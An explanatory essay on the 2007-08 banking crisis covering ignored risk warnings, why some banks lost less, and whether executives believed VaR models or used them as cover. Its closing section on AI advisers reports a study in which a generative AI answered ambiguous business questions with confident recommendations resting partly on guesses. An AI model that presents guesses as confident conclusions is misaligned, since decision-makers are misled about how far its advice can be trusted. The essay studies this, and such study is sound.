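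Citigroup sold about 80 percent of these loans with a guarantee that they met its standards, and buyers could make it buy back any that did not. If the loans it sold had the same defect rate as the sample, the bank was guaranteeing about $24 billion of defective loans a year.

Bowen warned the committee and every level of management in the consumer lending group, including its chief risk officer. His own manager, Owen Davis, supported him, and the unit responsible for internal controls confirmed the problem. Citigroup kept buying loans, and the defect rate rose above 80 percent in 2007. Bowen also objected to several purchases of subprime loans because the chief risk officer had changed many underwriting decisions from "turn down" to "approved".

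On November 3, 2007, he wrote to Robert Rubin and three other executives about "breakdowns of internal controls" and possible unrecognized losses, according to American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks*.

Davis had lost all his responsibilities by early 2007, EdgeProp reports. Bowen told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he went from supervising 220 people to two and received a smaller bonus and a worse performance review, according to New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015). Citigroup put him on paid leave in February 2008. The bank disputed his account and said it had promptly reviewed the issues and taken corrective action. Bowen said he did not know whether anyone had acted on his warnings, according to Newsday.

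Bowen's evidence came from the loan files, which Citigroup's CDO risk managers never examined. But a borrower whose file is missing a document will not necessarily default. In its 2009 accounts, Citigroup disclosed a charge of $493 million for loans it might have to buy back from the government-sponsored mortgage companies, far less than the $34 billion it lost on mortgage CDOs.

The investment bank also got its loans elsewhere. Susan Mills, who ran its mortgage finance group, testified that it bought them from outside lenders and checked them against those lenders' own guidelines (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Official Transcript*, 2010). Even if Citigroup had acted on everything Bowen said, it would probably still have held $43 billion of super senior positions.

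### Merrill Lynch and New Century

Much of the evidence about Merrill Lynch comes from people who spoke after the losses. Former executives, who had reason to blame their former colleagues, said that the head of bond trading, Osman Semerci, silenced people who warned about the firm's risks. They also said that Ahmass Fakahany, the vice chairman who oversaw risk management, loosened controls, according to a New York Times article reposted by Shareholder Forum (2008).

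But Janet Tavakoli, a consultant, had described something similar in print that spring, before the big write-downs. In *Merrill's Mal de MER*, Tavakoli (2007) recalls writing that Merrill's highly paid credit managers had their boots on the necks of its risk managers. She had suggested that the risk managers leave and bet against the positions they were failing to control.

John Breit, a former physicist, had once been Merrill's head of market risk, with access to the board. McLean and Nocera (2010), in *All The Devils Are Here*, recount that he had not spoken to Stan O'Neal, the chief executive, for years when O'Neal sent for him in September 2007, having heard that he had a model of the firm's losses. Breit said that it was only a rough calculation, and that he expected a loss of $6 billion, possibly much more. The official estimate given to the board in July was $73 million, and Merrill's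 write-downs reached $7.9 billion in October. Breit's estimate was far closer, but by September Merrill could not have sold much of its holdings.

Patricia Lindsay was in charge of detecting fraud at the subprime lender New Century. She told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that when she questioned a loan, managers told her to prove that it was bad. With "stated income" loans, borrowers declared what they earned and New Century no longer collected evidence of it, so she often had no document that could prove a lie. The managers then called the loan a business decision and approved it.

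### Why the warnings had so little effect

Most of these people gave their warnings while business was good. UBS's investment bank had record results in 2006. Bowen recalled quarterly memos congratulating Citigroup's mortgage staff on their growth, as the bank rose from thirteenth place among US mortgage lenders in 2001 to third in late 2006. *The Story of John Breit* (2013) points out that a risk manager adds nothing visible to quarterly profits and may reduce them in a boom.

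Low rank also mattered, but it doesn't explain every case. Bowen was several levels below the chief executive, and Breit had lost his access to the board. UBS's auditors spoke directly to a group risk committee, yet the bank still did not reduce its super senior tranches.

Most of the warnings also included no estimate of potential losses. Bookstaber described a cartoon in which a man complains to a risk manager, "Be careful? That's all you can tell me". Executives heard that the mortgage market was getting worse or that AAA ratings could mislead, while their own reports gave precise figures showing little or no risk. Breit, however, gave a figure, and O'Neal wanted to hear it.

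Managers also could not judge some disputes themselves. A bank director in 1997 had no way to decide between Taleb, a trader with long experience, and Jorion, a professor who had written a book on the subject. To act on the warning at Citigroup, senior managers would have had to side with an underwriter against a chief risk officer. In either case, they could have asked, without using any mathematics, how much the bank would lose if the critic was right.

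False alarms are harder to assess because inquiries look for warnings about positions that went wrong, not for memos that predicted disasters that never came. Some famous warnings came so early that an executive who heeded them could have looked wrong for years. Alan Greenspan told the commission that he had warned inside the Federal Reserve in 2002 that the housing boom could not continue indefinitely, and the boom lasted about four more years. Taleb criticized VaR a decade before the crisis, and in the last years before it, losses exceeded most banks' VaR much less often than the models predicted.

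Even so, banks could have afforded many false alarms about super senior tranches, because the tranches earned so little. In the earlier example of a $10 billion holding, a crisis cost 300 years of income. If the bank can still sell at full price, selling in response to a warning makes financial sense when the warning has more than a 1-in-300 chance of proving right that year.

Closing the whole CDO business would have cost more. At Citigroup it brought in less than $540 million in its best year, against an eventual loss of $34 billion, so closing it would have been worthwhile if the chance of that loss was more than about 1 in 63. But anyone making this calculation in 2006 would have needed an estimate of the possible loss. Citigroup's stress tests showed almost none, so giving up even a small, steady profit did not look worthwhile.

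## Why did some firms with the same models lose less?

Some firms did give up that profit, or paid to get out of mortgage positions while they still could. Every large bank could calculate VaR and saw the same credit ratings. If those tools alone had caused the losses, the banks should have fared about the same. Some lost far less than others, so comparing them is the best available test of whether the fault lay in the models or in how people used them.

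### What supervisors found at eleven firms

In November 2007, supervisors from five countries met senior managers at eleven large banks and securities firms to ask how well their risk management had worked. The Senior Supervisors Group published the findings in March 2008 as *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*, without naming the firms. The largest losses came from super senior tranches that some firms had decided to keep.

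Managers at the firms that did better shared information more widely. Some took their concerns to top executives as early as the summer of 2006, which gave their firms up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still affordable. Some firms also used what their consumer lenders knew about defaults to decide how many mortgage securities to hold for new CDOs.

The firms that lost less doubted the rating agencies' view of complex securities and employed people to examine the underlying assets. The Senior Supervisors Group found that a few had their own valuation models for subprime super senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 and generally avoided large unexpected write-downs. The firms with bigger losses mostly lacked such models, although they had sophisticated methods of their own for judging credit in other businesses. So the firms did not all have the same models, and the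 ones that lost most had relied on the rating agencies' models and done too little modelling of these securities themselves.

Once the market turned, some of the better firms made a trading desk sell part of a position to find out its price. Suppose a bank values $10 billion of tranches at 100 cents on the dollar and sells $50 million of them at 90. It loses $5 million on the sale and learns that the rest may be worth about $1 billion less than its books show. A hurried sale can fetch too low a price, so managers still have to judge how far to trust that price. A manager whose bonus depends on the recorded value has a reason not to order such a sale.

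Managers at the firms that did better looked at several measures that rested on different assumptions, sometimes including the total size of a position before hedges. More up-to-date VaR figures would not have helped as much. When firms recalculated VaR with prices from the turmoil, most got figures 30 to 80 percent higher. But UBS counted its hedged super senior tranches as adding nothing to VaR, so even an 80 percent increase would have left their contribution at zero.

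The supervisors also noticed that some of the better firms had leaders with experience in capital markets. This gives the common account a little support, but Maheras and Rubin both had such experience, and it did not protect Citigroup. None of the firms cited a lack of independence among risk managers as a problem, but at the weaker firms, risk managers had less contact with the people running the businesses.

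The supervisors knew which firms had lost most before they asked their questions, which may have made the habits of the firms that lost less look better than they were. Their review also covered events only through the end of 2007, and Bear Stearns collapsed within weeks of its publication. The Senior Supervisors Group's later report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, concentrated on funding and liquidity. A firm could value its mortgages well and still fail if lenders stopped renewing its loans.

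### Goldman Sachs and ten days of losses

In late 2006 the investment bank Goldman Sachs was long subprime mortgages, so it would lose money if their prices fell. Much of its position was in the ABX, a new index that tracked twenty subprime mortgage securities. Hinkley (2010), in *Interview of Craig Broderick, Chief Risk Officer*, summarized Broderick's account for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The mortgage department's one-day VaR was only about $12 million to $13 million at 95 percent confidence, but the business had lost money ten days in a row. This worried David Viniar, the chief financial officer, and he called a meeting. Broderick did not attend, and the summary dates the meeting a year too late. However, in *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Viniar also said he called it because of a pattern of daily losses.

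A VaR backtest can miss a run of small losses. If the department had lost $5 million on each of the ten days, no single loss would have exceeded its one-day VaR of $12.5 million, but the $50 million total would have exceeded the ten-day VaR of about $40 million (12.5 × √10). A losing streak is still weak evidence of a problem. If each day is a coin toss, a desk will have a ten-day losing streak about once every eight years, so a firm with dozens of desks will see several a year. Viniar could investigate false alarms because a meeting takes little time.

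Emails in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of hearing exhibits, show that risk staff sent Viniar an analysis on December 13 and that he spent about two hours the next day with mortgage traders, risk managers and the controllers who check valuations. The analysis identified the three desks with long subprime positions and showed how they had hedged them. The meeting covered six kinds of exposure, including the ABX, unsold loans and securities waiting to go into CDOs.

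Viniar called the ABX position "reasonably sensible" but "just too big", and said Goldman might have to spend a little to shrink it. Daniel Sparks, who ran the mortgage department, listed seven things to do, including selling more of the index and valuing the securities held for CDOs about once a week instead of once a quarter.

Viniar testified that the people at the meeting reached no definite view of where the market was going. Some people at Goldman thought the fall in prices was a chance to buy. Broderick recalled the managers reasoning that mortgages had become more volatile and earned too little to justify much risk. They could act on that reasoning without agreeing about house prices.

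The desk had started the quarter with a long position of $6 billion in securities rated BBB−. One of its traders, Joshua Birnbaum, later wrote that the market had fallen 25 points by February. Without hedges, a fall of that size on $6 billion would have cost $1.5 billion, about 120 times the department's daily VaR.

Goldman's main advantage was that it revalued nearly everything at market prices every day and its finance chief, Viniar, read the results. That was easier for Goldman because the ABX traded regularly. Citigroup carried its super senior tranches at roughly what they had cost, so an equally diligent finance chief there would have seen no daily losses on them. Goldman also tried to avoid keeping tranches that it could not sell. It had no special insight into credit ratings. Broderick said that its credit staff mostly relied on the ratings for securities that came in through ordinary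 trading, and he could not recall the firm concluding that the ratings on structured products were too high.

In August 2007 two of Goldman's measures gave opposite results for whether the firm was long or short. According to Broderick, it was short by the VaR model and long by a stress test that assumed wider credit spreads. An email that April had described the firm as "long the good stuff and short the bad stuff". Such a position can produce both results, as it could for a hypothetical bank that was long $10 billion of AAA securities and short $2 billion of BBB ones.

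| | AAA securities | BBB securities | Bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bad day | Fall 0.1%, losing $10 million | Fall 2%, gaining $40 million | Gains $30 million |
| Panic | Fall 10%, losing $1 billion | Fall 40%, gaining $800 million | Loses $200 million |

A VaR model that uses recent prices would show this bank as short, while a severe stress test would show it as long. An executive who saw only the VaR figure would think that a collapse in mortgage prices could only help the bank.

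Goldman also went well beyond reducing its risk, moving its mortgage desk from $6 billion long to $10 billion short during the first quarter of 2007. Senior managers repeatedly let the mortgage department exceed its VaR limits, and by mid-August mortgages accounted for more than half of the firm's VaR. Viniar denied that Goldman had bet on anything, noting that residential mortgages had brought in less than $500 million of net revenue in 2007 and that the total for 2007 and 2008 together was negative. The Senate investigators found that the short positions had earned billions. Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive, said in November 2007, "We lost money, then made more than we lost because of shorts." The two sets of figures are compatible because losses on other mortgage holdings used up most of the gains.

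This makes Goldman a weaker example of pure caution, since some of its success came from a large bet that turned out well. Goldman also showed some restraint. In February, Sparks told his traders to buy back $3 billion of short positions in a single day, even at a poor price, and to "show respect for risk".

### JPMorgan and the tranche it could not sell

Bill Winters, who helped run JPMorgan's investment bank from 2004 to 2009, told Frontline's *The Financial Crisis* that every year consultants compared the bank's earnings from mortgage securities and similar products with its rivals'. As he remembered it, they reported that JPMorgan had made $100 million and the best firm $400 million, and in later years the best firm's figure rose to $600 million and then $1.2 billion. When the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, asked why the bank was falling behind, Winters replied that perhaps they were not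 clever enough, or not prepared to take the same risks.

The super senior tranche was the main obstacle to JPMorgan's CDO deals. In 2005 the heads of its CDO unit told their bosses that they could not see how to complete a deal without the bank keeping that tranche, according to ProPublica's *JPMorgan Gets Into the Game and Loses*. In its early deals, which used corporate loans, the bank had kept such a tranche, the top 85 percent, and Euromoney's *How the structured credit revolution started* notes that this part had a theoretical VaR of zero. JPMorgan therefore had the same reassuring figure as UBS, but Winters said it began to sell this risk too once it found buyers.

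JPMorgan also charged its desks more for using its balance sheet than other banks seemed to. In the UBS example, a $10 billion holding earned $10 million a year from an interest gap of 0.1 percentage points. If the bank charged the desk another 0.2 points for funding, the holding would lose $10 million a year, and the desk would have no reason to keep it even if everyone believed its AAA rating. The Senior Supervisors Group found that the better firms in its survey generally made such charges.

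Early accounts credited JPMorgan's leaders with more foresight. Salon's *How J.P. Morgan escaped the squeeze* (2008) quotes an admiring Fortune profile in which Winters and his colleague Steven Black realized in 2006 that the bonds were not as solid as investors still thought. Time, summarizing Gillian Tett's book *Fool's Gold*, reported that the bank's derivatives team had thought mortgage CDOs too risky and that Dimon had agreed. But Winters told Frontline, "We didn't know what was going on." He had assumed that rivals were buying mortgages more cheaply or had found someone to take the risk. He did not conclude until 2007 that they had been keeping it.

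Winters's version is more believable because it flatters him less. It also makes JPMorgan's decision easier to imitate, because any executive can refuse to copy a business whose profits nobody can explain, without having to foresee a housing crash, which few can do. JPMorgan did not refuse completely. By mid-2006 it was hiring people to expand its CDO team, and in early 2007 it arranged a CDO with the hedge fund Magnetar. One trading desk also broke the bank's rules and lost a lot of money on subprime mortgages.

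### The standing of risk managers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk management usually goes with smaller losses, which case studies of a few famous firms cannot show. They studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which owned 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From the companies' annual filings, they built an index of how important and independent each company's risk managers were and how well its board oversaw risk. The index included, for example, whether a company had an officer in charge of risk for the whole firm and how senior that officer was.

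Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself in other years from 1995 to 2010, higher scores still went with lower tail risk. In an earlier draft, they found that companies with a high score in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without a guarantee from the government-sponsored mortgage companies.

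The results do not prove that risk managers prevented losses, because a cautious bank may both avoid dangerous assets and give its risk managers more power. Some evidence supports this explanation. Companies with high tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian default, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other companies did. Ellul and Yerramilli used further statistical tests to argue that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the results, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

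The sample also excludes UBS, which is Swiss, and Goldman, which became a bank holding company only in 2008. Company filings are weak evidence of how much power risk managers actually have, as Citigroup's formally independent risk function showed.

### Luck, timing and the need for buyers

Goldman could easily have made the opposite decision. The Senate inquiry's later report, also called *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, quotes a September 2006 email in which Birnbaum wrote that his bosses wanted to know "if we should exit or double down". If house prices had recovered in 2007, Viniar's decision would have looked like an expensive overreaction to two bad weeks. JPMorgan was lucky with its timing, because the market collapsed about a year after it began to expand. Its large trading loss in 2012 is another reason not to treat caution as a fixed trait of the bank.

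The firms' businesses also made some choices easier than others. Goldman preferred to trade its holdings quickly, while UBS's cheap funding encouraged it to hold securities for years. These differences may explain part of the gap in losses, even if no firm used its models more wisely than another.

Goldman also reduced its losses by passing some of them to other investors. In December 2006 it sold Hudson Mezzanine, a $2 billion CDO in which it was the only party betting that the mortgage securities would fail. It later sold about $300 million of another CDO, Timberwolf, to a Bear Stearns fund that collapsed the following summer. Timberwolf lost 80 percent of its value within five months. Not every bank could have escaped this way, because each sale needed a buyer. But more banks could have declined, as JPMorgan mostly did, to make CDOs whose largest tranche they could not sell. That would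 have left fewer super senior tranches for anyone to lose money on.

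## Did executives believe the models or use them as cover?

Executives at the firms that kept their super senior tranches could point to figures showing that the tranches were safe. They may have believed those figures, or only found them useful because a board, an auditor or a regulator would accept them. Executives who believed the figures should have behaved differently from those who only needed cover.

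| | If he believed the figures | If he used them only as cover |
|---|---|---|
| His own money | Keeps his shares in the bank and buys property | Sells or hedges before prices fall |
| Private messages | Match the official reports | Contain doubts that the official reports leave out |
| Choice of model | Accepts a better model even if it shows more risk | Prefers whichever model shows less risk |
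| Nearing a risk limit | Reduces the position | Gets the limit raised or the model changed |

These signs do not always separate belief from cover, because the same person can believe a figure and use it as cover. An executive can also be sure that a position is safe, think that VaR is nonsense, and cite the VaR anyway because the regulator accepts it. He would invest his own money just as someone who believed the model would. Private investments therefore show whether people expected a crash, and only indirectly whether they trusted a model.

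### What insiders did with their own money

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission looked for but found no evidence that UBS managers had "consciously incurred incalculable risks for the sole purpose of obtaining a higher bonus", or that risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. Even when the market began to fall, the people who had built the positions thought UBS had enough protection. The finding about managers is narrow, because few people act solely for a bonus. A manager who is fairly sure that a position is safe, and whose pay depends on it, has little reason to investigate further.

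House purchases are better evidence, because they date from before the losses and the buyers risked their own money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) took 400 names from the guest list of the mortgage securities industry's main conference in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, at firms that included Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS. The study used public records to trace every home the 400 owned between 2000 and 2010, and did the same for two groups with no special knowledge of housing: 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers of similar age living in the same places as the conference guests.

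People who foresaw a crash would have sold homes, or at least stopped buying them. In 2005, near the top of the boom, securitization managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per hundred homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The managers were also less likely to sell a home without buying another, at a rate of 2.4 per hundred, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, although California's boom was much bigger and should have been easier to spot.

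From 2000 to 2010, the managers' home trading lowered their return by 3.8 percentage points compared with keeping the homes they started with. The analysts and the lawyers each lost about 2 points. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that bought them, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had known the securities were bad.

The managers may just have had more money to spend, since their average income at the time of a purchase rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But managers who expected a crash in their own industry would also have expected their bonuses to stop, and would probably have spent cautiously relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that they did. The managers also didn't pass more of the risk to their lenders, as the typical mortgage stayed at about 80 percent of the price.

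The study covers middle managers, who were unlikely to be subprime borrowers. Lawsuits later turned up emails in which some of their colleagues called mortgage securities garbage. Most of these emails came from people who issued CDOs, and few came from top executives. A trader could hold this opinion and still buy a house, because bad loans alone could make a CDO's lower tranches fail, while the super senior tranche was in serious danger only if house prices fell across the country. The house purchases suggest that few people in the business expected such a fall.

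*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined chief executives' holdings in their own banks at 95 US banks, including investment banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times what he earned that year. The average shareholding was worth $61.5 million. By the end of 2008, the average loss was $31.5 million, nearly all of it on shares the executives had kept. The median loss was $5.1 million, because a few executives had enormous holdings. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales in those two years. The researchers also searched for contracts protecting the executives against a fall in the share price, which executives were legally required to report, and found none.

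Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse during the crisis. A stake larger by one standard deviation was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these executives took risks they expected to benefit shareholders and themselves. Executives who knew the figures were wrong would have been unlikely to do this, although an executive with doubts might also have kept his shares because a large public sale would have alarmed investors or led to a lawsuit.

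### The money they had already taken out

The five top executives at Bear Stearns and the five at Lehman Brothers came out far ahead despite their losses when the firms collapsed, though the press had described them as ruined. *The Wages of Failure* (2010), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann and the economist Alma Cohen, adds up what these executives had received since 2000. The Bear Stearns team had taken out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, an average of $280 million each, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Both totals were well above the value of the shares the executives had held at the start of the period.

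The working paper *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* agrees with Bebchuk and his co-authors rather than with Fahlenbrach and Stulz. It argues that executives' pay encouraged them to take excessive risks, which benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

The two studies measure different things, so they disagree less than they appear to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that chief executives mostly did not sell off their shares before the crash. Bebchuk and his co-authors found that the crash did not leave the executives at these two firms poorer than when they started. An executive who sells shares every year to buy other things isn't necessarily predicting disaster, but he has less reason to check a comforting number than an owner who would lose everything. The Swiss commission found it "irritating" that some of the people responsible at UBS had left its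 investment bank with considerable payments, which their contracts guaranteed.

### The alibi

In his 1997 reply to Jorion, Taleb called VaR "the alibi bankers will give shareholders (and the bailing-out taxpayer)". He predicted that after a disaster, a bank would point to its risk reports as proof that it had been careful and blame the loss on an event too unlikely to foresee.

In August 2007, when funds that Goldman Sachs managed with computer models lost heavily, the firm's David Viniar told the Financial Times that they had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On a bell curve, the expected wait for one such day is more than 10¹³⁷ days, so either the funds' estimate of a standard deviation was far too low or the bell curve did not apply. Viniar's remark made a modelling error sound like an event beyond the firm's control. He may simply have been describing the models'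 output, though, and Goldman had acted on a run of small losses in December 2006 without waiting for a model-based explanation.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made a broader version of the argument in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). Organizations have to manage both the risks of their business and the risk of being blamed, and Power thought the second task was crowding out the first. A manager who turns out to be wrong can defend himself more easily if he followed a documented process than if he used his own judgment. So managers come to prefer processes that leave a record, even when they would learn more from a less formal inquiry.

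Power was interpreting a trend, not measuring one. His account does not require anybody to be cynical, since a risk controller can fill in every form and sincerely think that this is controlling risk. But it predicts that people will prefer figures that others will accept over figures they have tested. The clearest examples are the quants who disliked the Gaussian copula but used it because accountants and risk controllers accepted its valuations. Citigroup also used its staff's favourable view of super senior tranches as a reason to leave them out of the subprime figure it gave investors.

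### When a low figure saves capital

Bank regulation gave firms a direct reason to prefer low VaR estimates. Under the Basel rules before the crisis, a bank had to hold capital of at least 3 times its average VaR to cover its trading risk. The multiplier rose in steps with the number of exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) in the past 250 trading days, and reached 4 at ten exceptions.

Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million and it reports half of that. An honest bank needs $300 million of capital. Even at the highest multiplier, the dishonest one needs only

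4 × $50 million = $200 million.

The penalty is too small to make up for the lower estimate. If daily results follow a bell curve, the bank will have an exception on about 12 percent of days, or about 31 a year, and will reach ten exceptions within about four months. A supervisor can then order it to fix the model, but a bank that is short of capital may badly need those four months.

Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng tested whether banks underreport their risk strategically in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). They found that when a bank's equity capital fell, it had more exceptions the next quarter, meaning that its VaR had become too low. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain. To check that weak banks were not just unlucky, they used the steps in the Basel penalty, where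 an extra exception raises the penalty sharply at some points and hardly at all at others.

Before 2007, most banks reported VaR figures that were too high. The same incentives can explain both overstatement and understatement, since a bank can keep overstating its risk only while it has plenty of capital. Neither pattern shows what the chief executive knew, because a small change in the choice of data can change VaR substantially without the executive noticing.

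*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, comes closer to separating belief from cover. It compares loans at German banks, which moved to a new capital regime one portfolio at a time. A bank's own model determined how much capital it needed for loans under the new regime, while the regulator set fixed amounts for the rest. The loans under the banks' models had lower estimated chances of default, yet more of them defaulted. The banks also charged those borrowers higher interest, so somebody in the bank evidently knew that the loans were riskier than the model's estimate. That person may not have run the model, since loan officers set interest rates and specialists produce the estimates. But the bank as a whole was using one estimate of risk to set interest rates and a lower one to satisfy its regulator.

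### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan had mostly stayed out of mortgage CDOs, but in 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives whose VaR it had recently halved by changing the model. The evidence of what people wrote at the time is unusually good because the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the bank's emails and published a 300-page report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013.

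The bank's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out. Traders in its London branch ran a portfolio of credit derivatives meant to gain value if companies got into financial trouble. At the end of 2011, the bank's managers wanted the portfolio to require less capital. Closing positions would have meant taking losses, so the traders added new ones that were supposed to offset the old. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value. One trader, Bruno Iksil, traded in such large amounts that others in the market called him the London Whale.

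In mid-January the portfolio pushed the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million for four days. Risk staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, to allow a temporary limit of $140 million, and told him that the investment office would soon have an improved model. Dimon answered, "I approve." On January 27 the office switched to the new model, and its VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The office was now under its own limit without having sold anything, and its traders kept buying.

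The man who built the model had never built a VaR model before. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to the next by hand. JPMorgan's internal inquiry later found an error in how the spreadsheets measured changes in default rates and correlations. The correct calculation divides the change by the average of the old and new values:

(new − old) / ((new + old)/2)

The spreadsheet divided by their sum:

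(new − old) / (new + old)

Every change therefore came out half as large as it should have. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a rise of 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent. The inquiry thought this had probably halved the volatility in the model and so lowered the VaR, but it could not tell when the error began. On May 10 the bank went back to the old model and told investors it had lost about $2 billion so far.

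Some evidence suggests that the investment office believed in its new model. Its staff had thought since 2011 that the old model overstated their risk, and they started work on a replacement before they had broken any limit. A separate group that reviewed models for the bank approved the new one. In April, Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as "a complete tempest in a teapot". He is unlikely to have said so in public if he had expected to announce a $2 billion loss a month later.

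The office's treatment of unwelcome figures suggests otherwise. Its staff pressed the reviewers to hurry while the breach continued. Early in 2012, a different measure, required by new capital rules, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office wrote that these numbers looked like "garbage", but they proved almost exactly right. Between January and the end of April, the office's positions breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and it usually responded by questioning the measure or raising the limit.

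None of this proves that anyone thought the $66 million figure was false. The staff found reasons to reject the high figure when they checked it, but they did not check the low one carefully enough to catch a simple arithmetic mistake. Whatever its builders believed, the new model gave the staff's superiors cover, because a report that would have shown a breach now looked normal. The old model had at least forced the office to ask permission, though it was no guide to the scale of the danger either, since the final loss was 47 times the higher VaR.

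### Beliefs that pay

Most of the people in these cases held beliefs that were good for business and had little reason to test them, which psychologists call motivated belief. Cheng and colleagues point out that their results fit this explanation, because bad incentives can make people optimistic as well as dishonest, and they cannot determine from their data why the managers were so confident.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper tested whether pay affects how lenders judge risk. They had experienced loan officers at commercial banks assess real loan applications under different pay schemes. Schemes that rewarded the officers more for making loans than for making good ones changed their lending decisions and also led them to rate the same loans as less risky.

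An organization can understate its risk even if every estimate is honest. Suppose a position's true risk is $100 million, and five modellers make unbiased estimates of $80 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $120 million. If the bank adopts the $80 million model because it requires the least capital, its official figure is 20 percent too low. The modeller believes his estimate, and the executive can truthfully say that an expert produced it.

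UBS had a similar problem. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission described a "chain reaction" that began when risk staff failed to analyse individual products closely enough. The levels of management above them did not catch the error, so it carried through to every later measure, from VaR to the stress tests. Each level was sincerely confident because the level below had already checked. This confidence also suited the board, which wanted the investment bank to catch up with its rivals but wanted to keep the group's appetite for risk low. A large business in which the reports showed no risk seemed to meet both goals.

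On balance, the evidence suggests that most senior executives believed the models, at least in the sense that they did not expect a crash. The use of models as cover is best documented among the more junior people who chose models, valued positions and drafted disclosures. The leaders were still partly responsible, since they set the pay and targets that made low figures welcome.

### Why the answer matters for remedies

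An executive who sincerely trusts a bad estimate can learn from a second estimate, a look at the mortgages, or an explanation of what the model leaves out. This information is of little use when an executive already doubts the estimate and is using it as cover, and a better understanding of the model may only help him defend it more fluently.

Whether executives use models as cover depends partly on what they can be punished for. If courts and regulators ask whether managers followed a reasonable process, managers will collect evidence that they did. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a lawsuit by Citigroup shareholders, who argued that the directors should have noticed the danger in subprime mortgages. The judge held that failing to recognize a business risk was not the same as acting in bad faith. He allowed one claim to proceed, over the exit package of Charles Prince, the former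 chief executive. Courts have good reasons for this approach, because directors who had to pay for every bad bet would be reluctant to approve risky ones. But it gives a plausible risk report legal value even when the report is wrong. British rules introduced in 2016 make named senior managers answerable for failures in their area if they did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent them, and records of model approvals can help show that they did.

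Pay that depends on a position's final result avoids this problem, since documentation cannot change that result. It works less well on executives who sincerely believe the models. The chief executives in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had much of their own wealth at stake and still did not see the danger, so making them hold more shares would probably not have changed their minds. Deferred pay is more promising for the traders and managers who choose the models, because they are closer to the evidence and can benefit from a low risk estimate long before the loss arrives.

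Firms can check a valuation without working out whether the trader sincerely believes it. The better firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's survey did this by ordering a desk to sell a small part of a position. If the valuation was too high, the sale price revealed it, whether the trader had believed the valuation or had been hiding the problem.

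## How does an AI adviser differ from a risk model?

Some executives and boards now consult an AI adviser, a general-purpose AI system that can discuss strategy in ordinary language, about decisions such as mergers. They can defer to it as bankers deferred to VaR or an AAA rating, and independent grounds for judging strategic advice are usually harder to find than grounds for judging a risk estimate. A bank that doubts a valuation can sell a small part of the position and see what price it gets, whereas a company cannot test a merger on a small scale first. But an AI adviser can also help an executive look for such grounds, which no risk model could do in 2007.

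### Who frames the question

A VaR model estimates a quantity that somebody chose in advance. UBS's estimate was misleading because of what its staff had left out of the calculation, but everyone could look up what it was supposed to measure. An AI adviser helps decide which question to answer. If a chief executive asks what to do about falling sales, the system offers an explanation of the fall, several possible responses and an argument for one of them. Any of these can be wrong, and the executive may never think of a response that the system left out.

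Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested how generative AI responds to badly posed questions. They wrote thirty business decisions, each with three deliberate ambiguities. In one, a company has built an AI companion that makes some users emotionally dependent. The company's constitution forbids this, a new investor demands as much daily use as possible, and the launch depends on a summit whose outcome is unstated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended limits and warnings for users, partly because these would fit the "likely outcomes" of the summit, about which it had no information. After management experts resolved all three ambiguities, Gemini made the same recommendation with a firmer plan. A manager who saw only the first answer could not have told from its confident tone that part of the argument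 was a guess.

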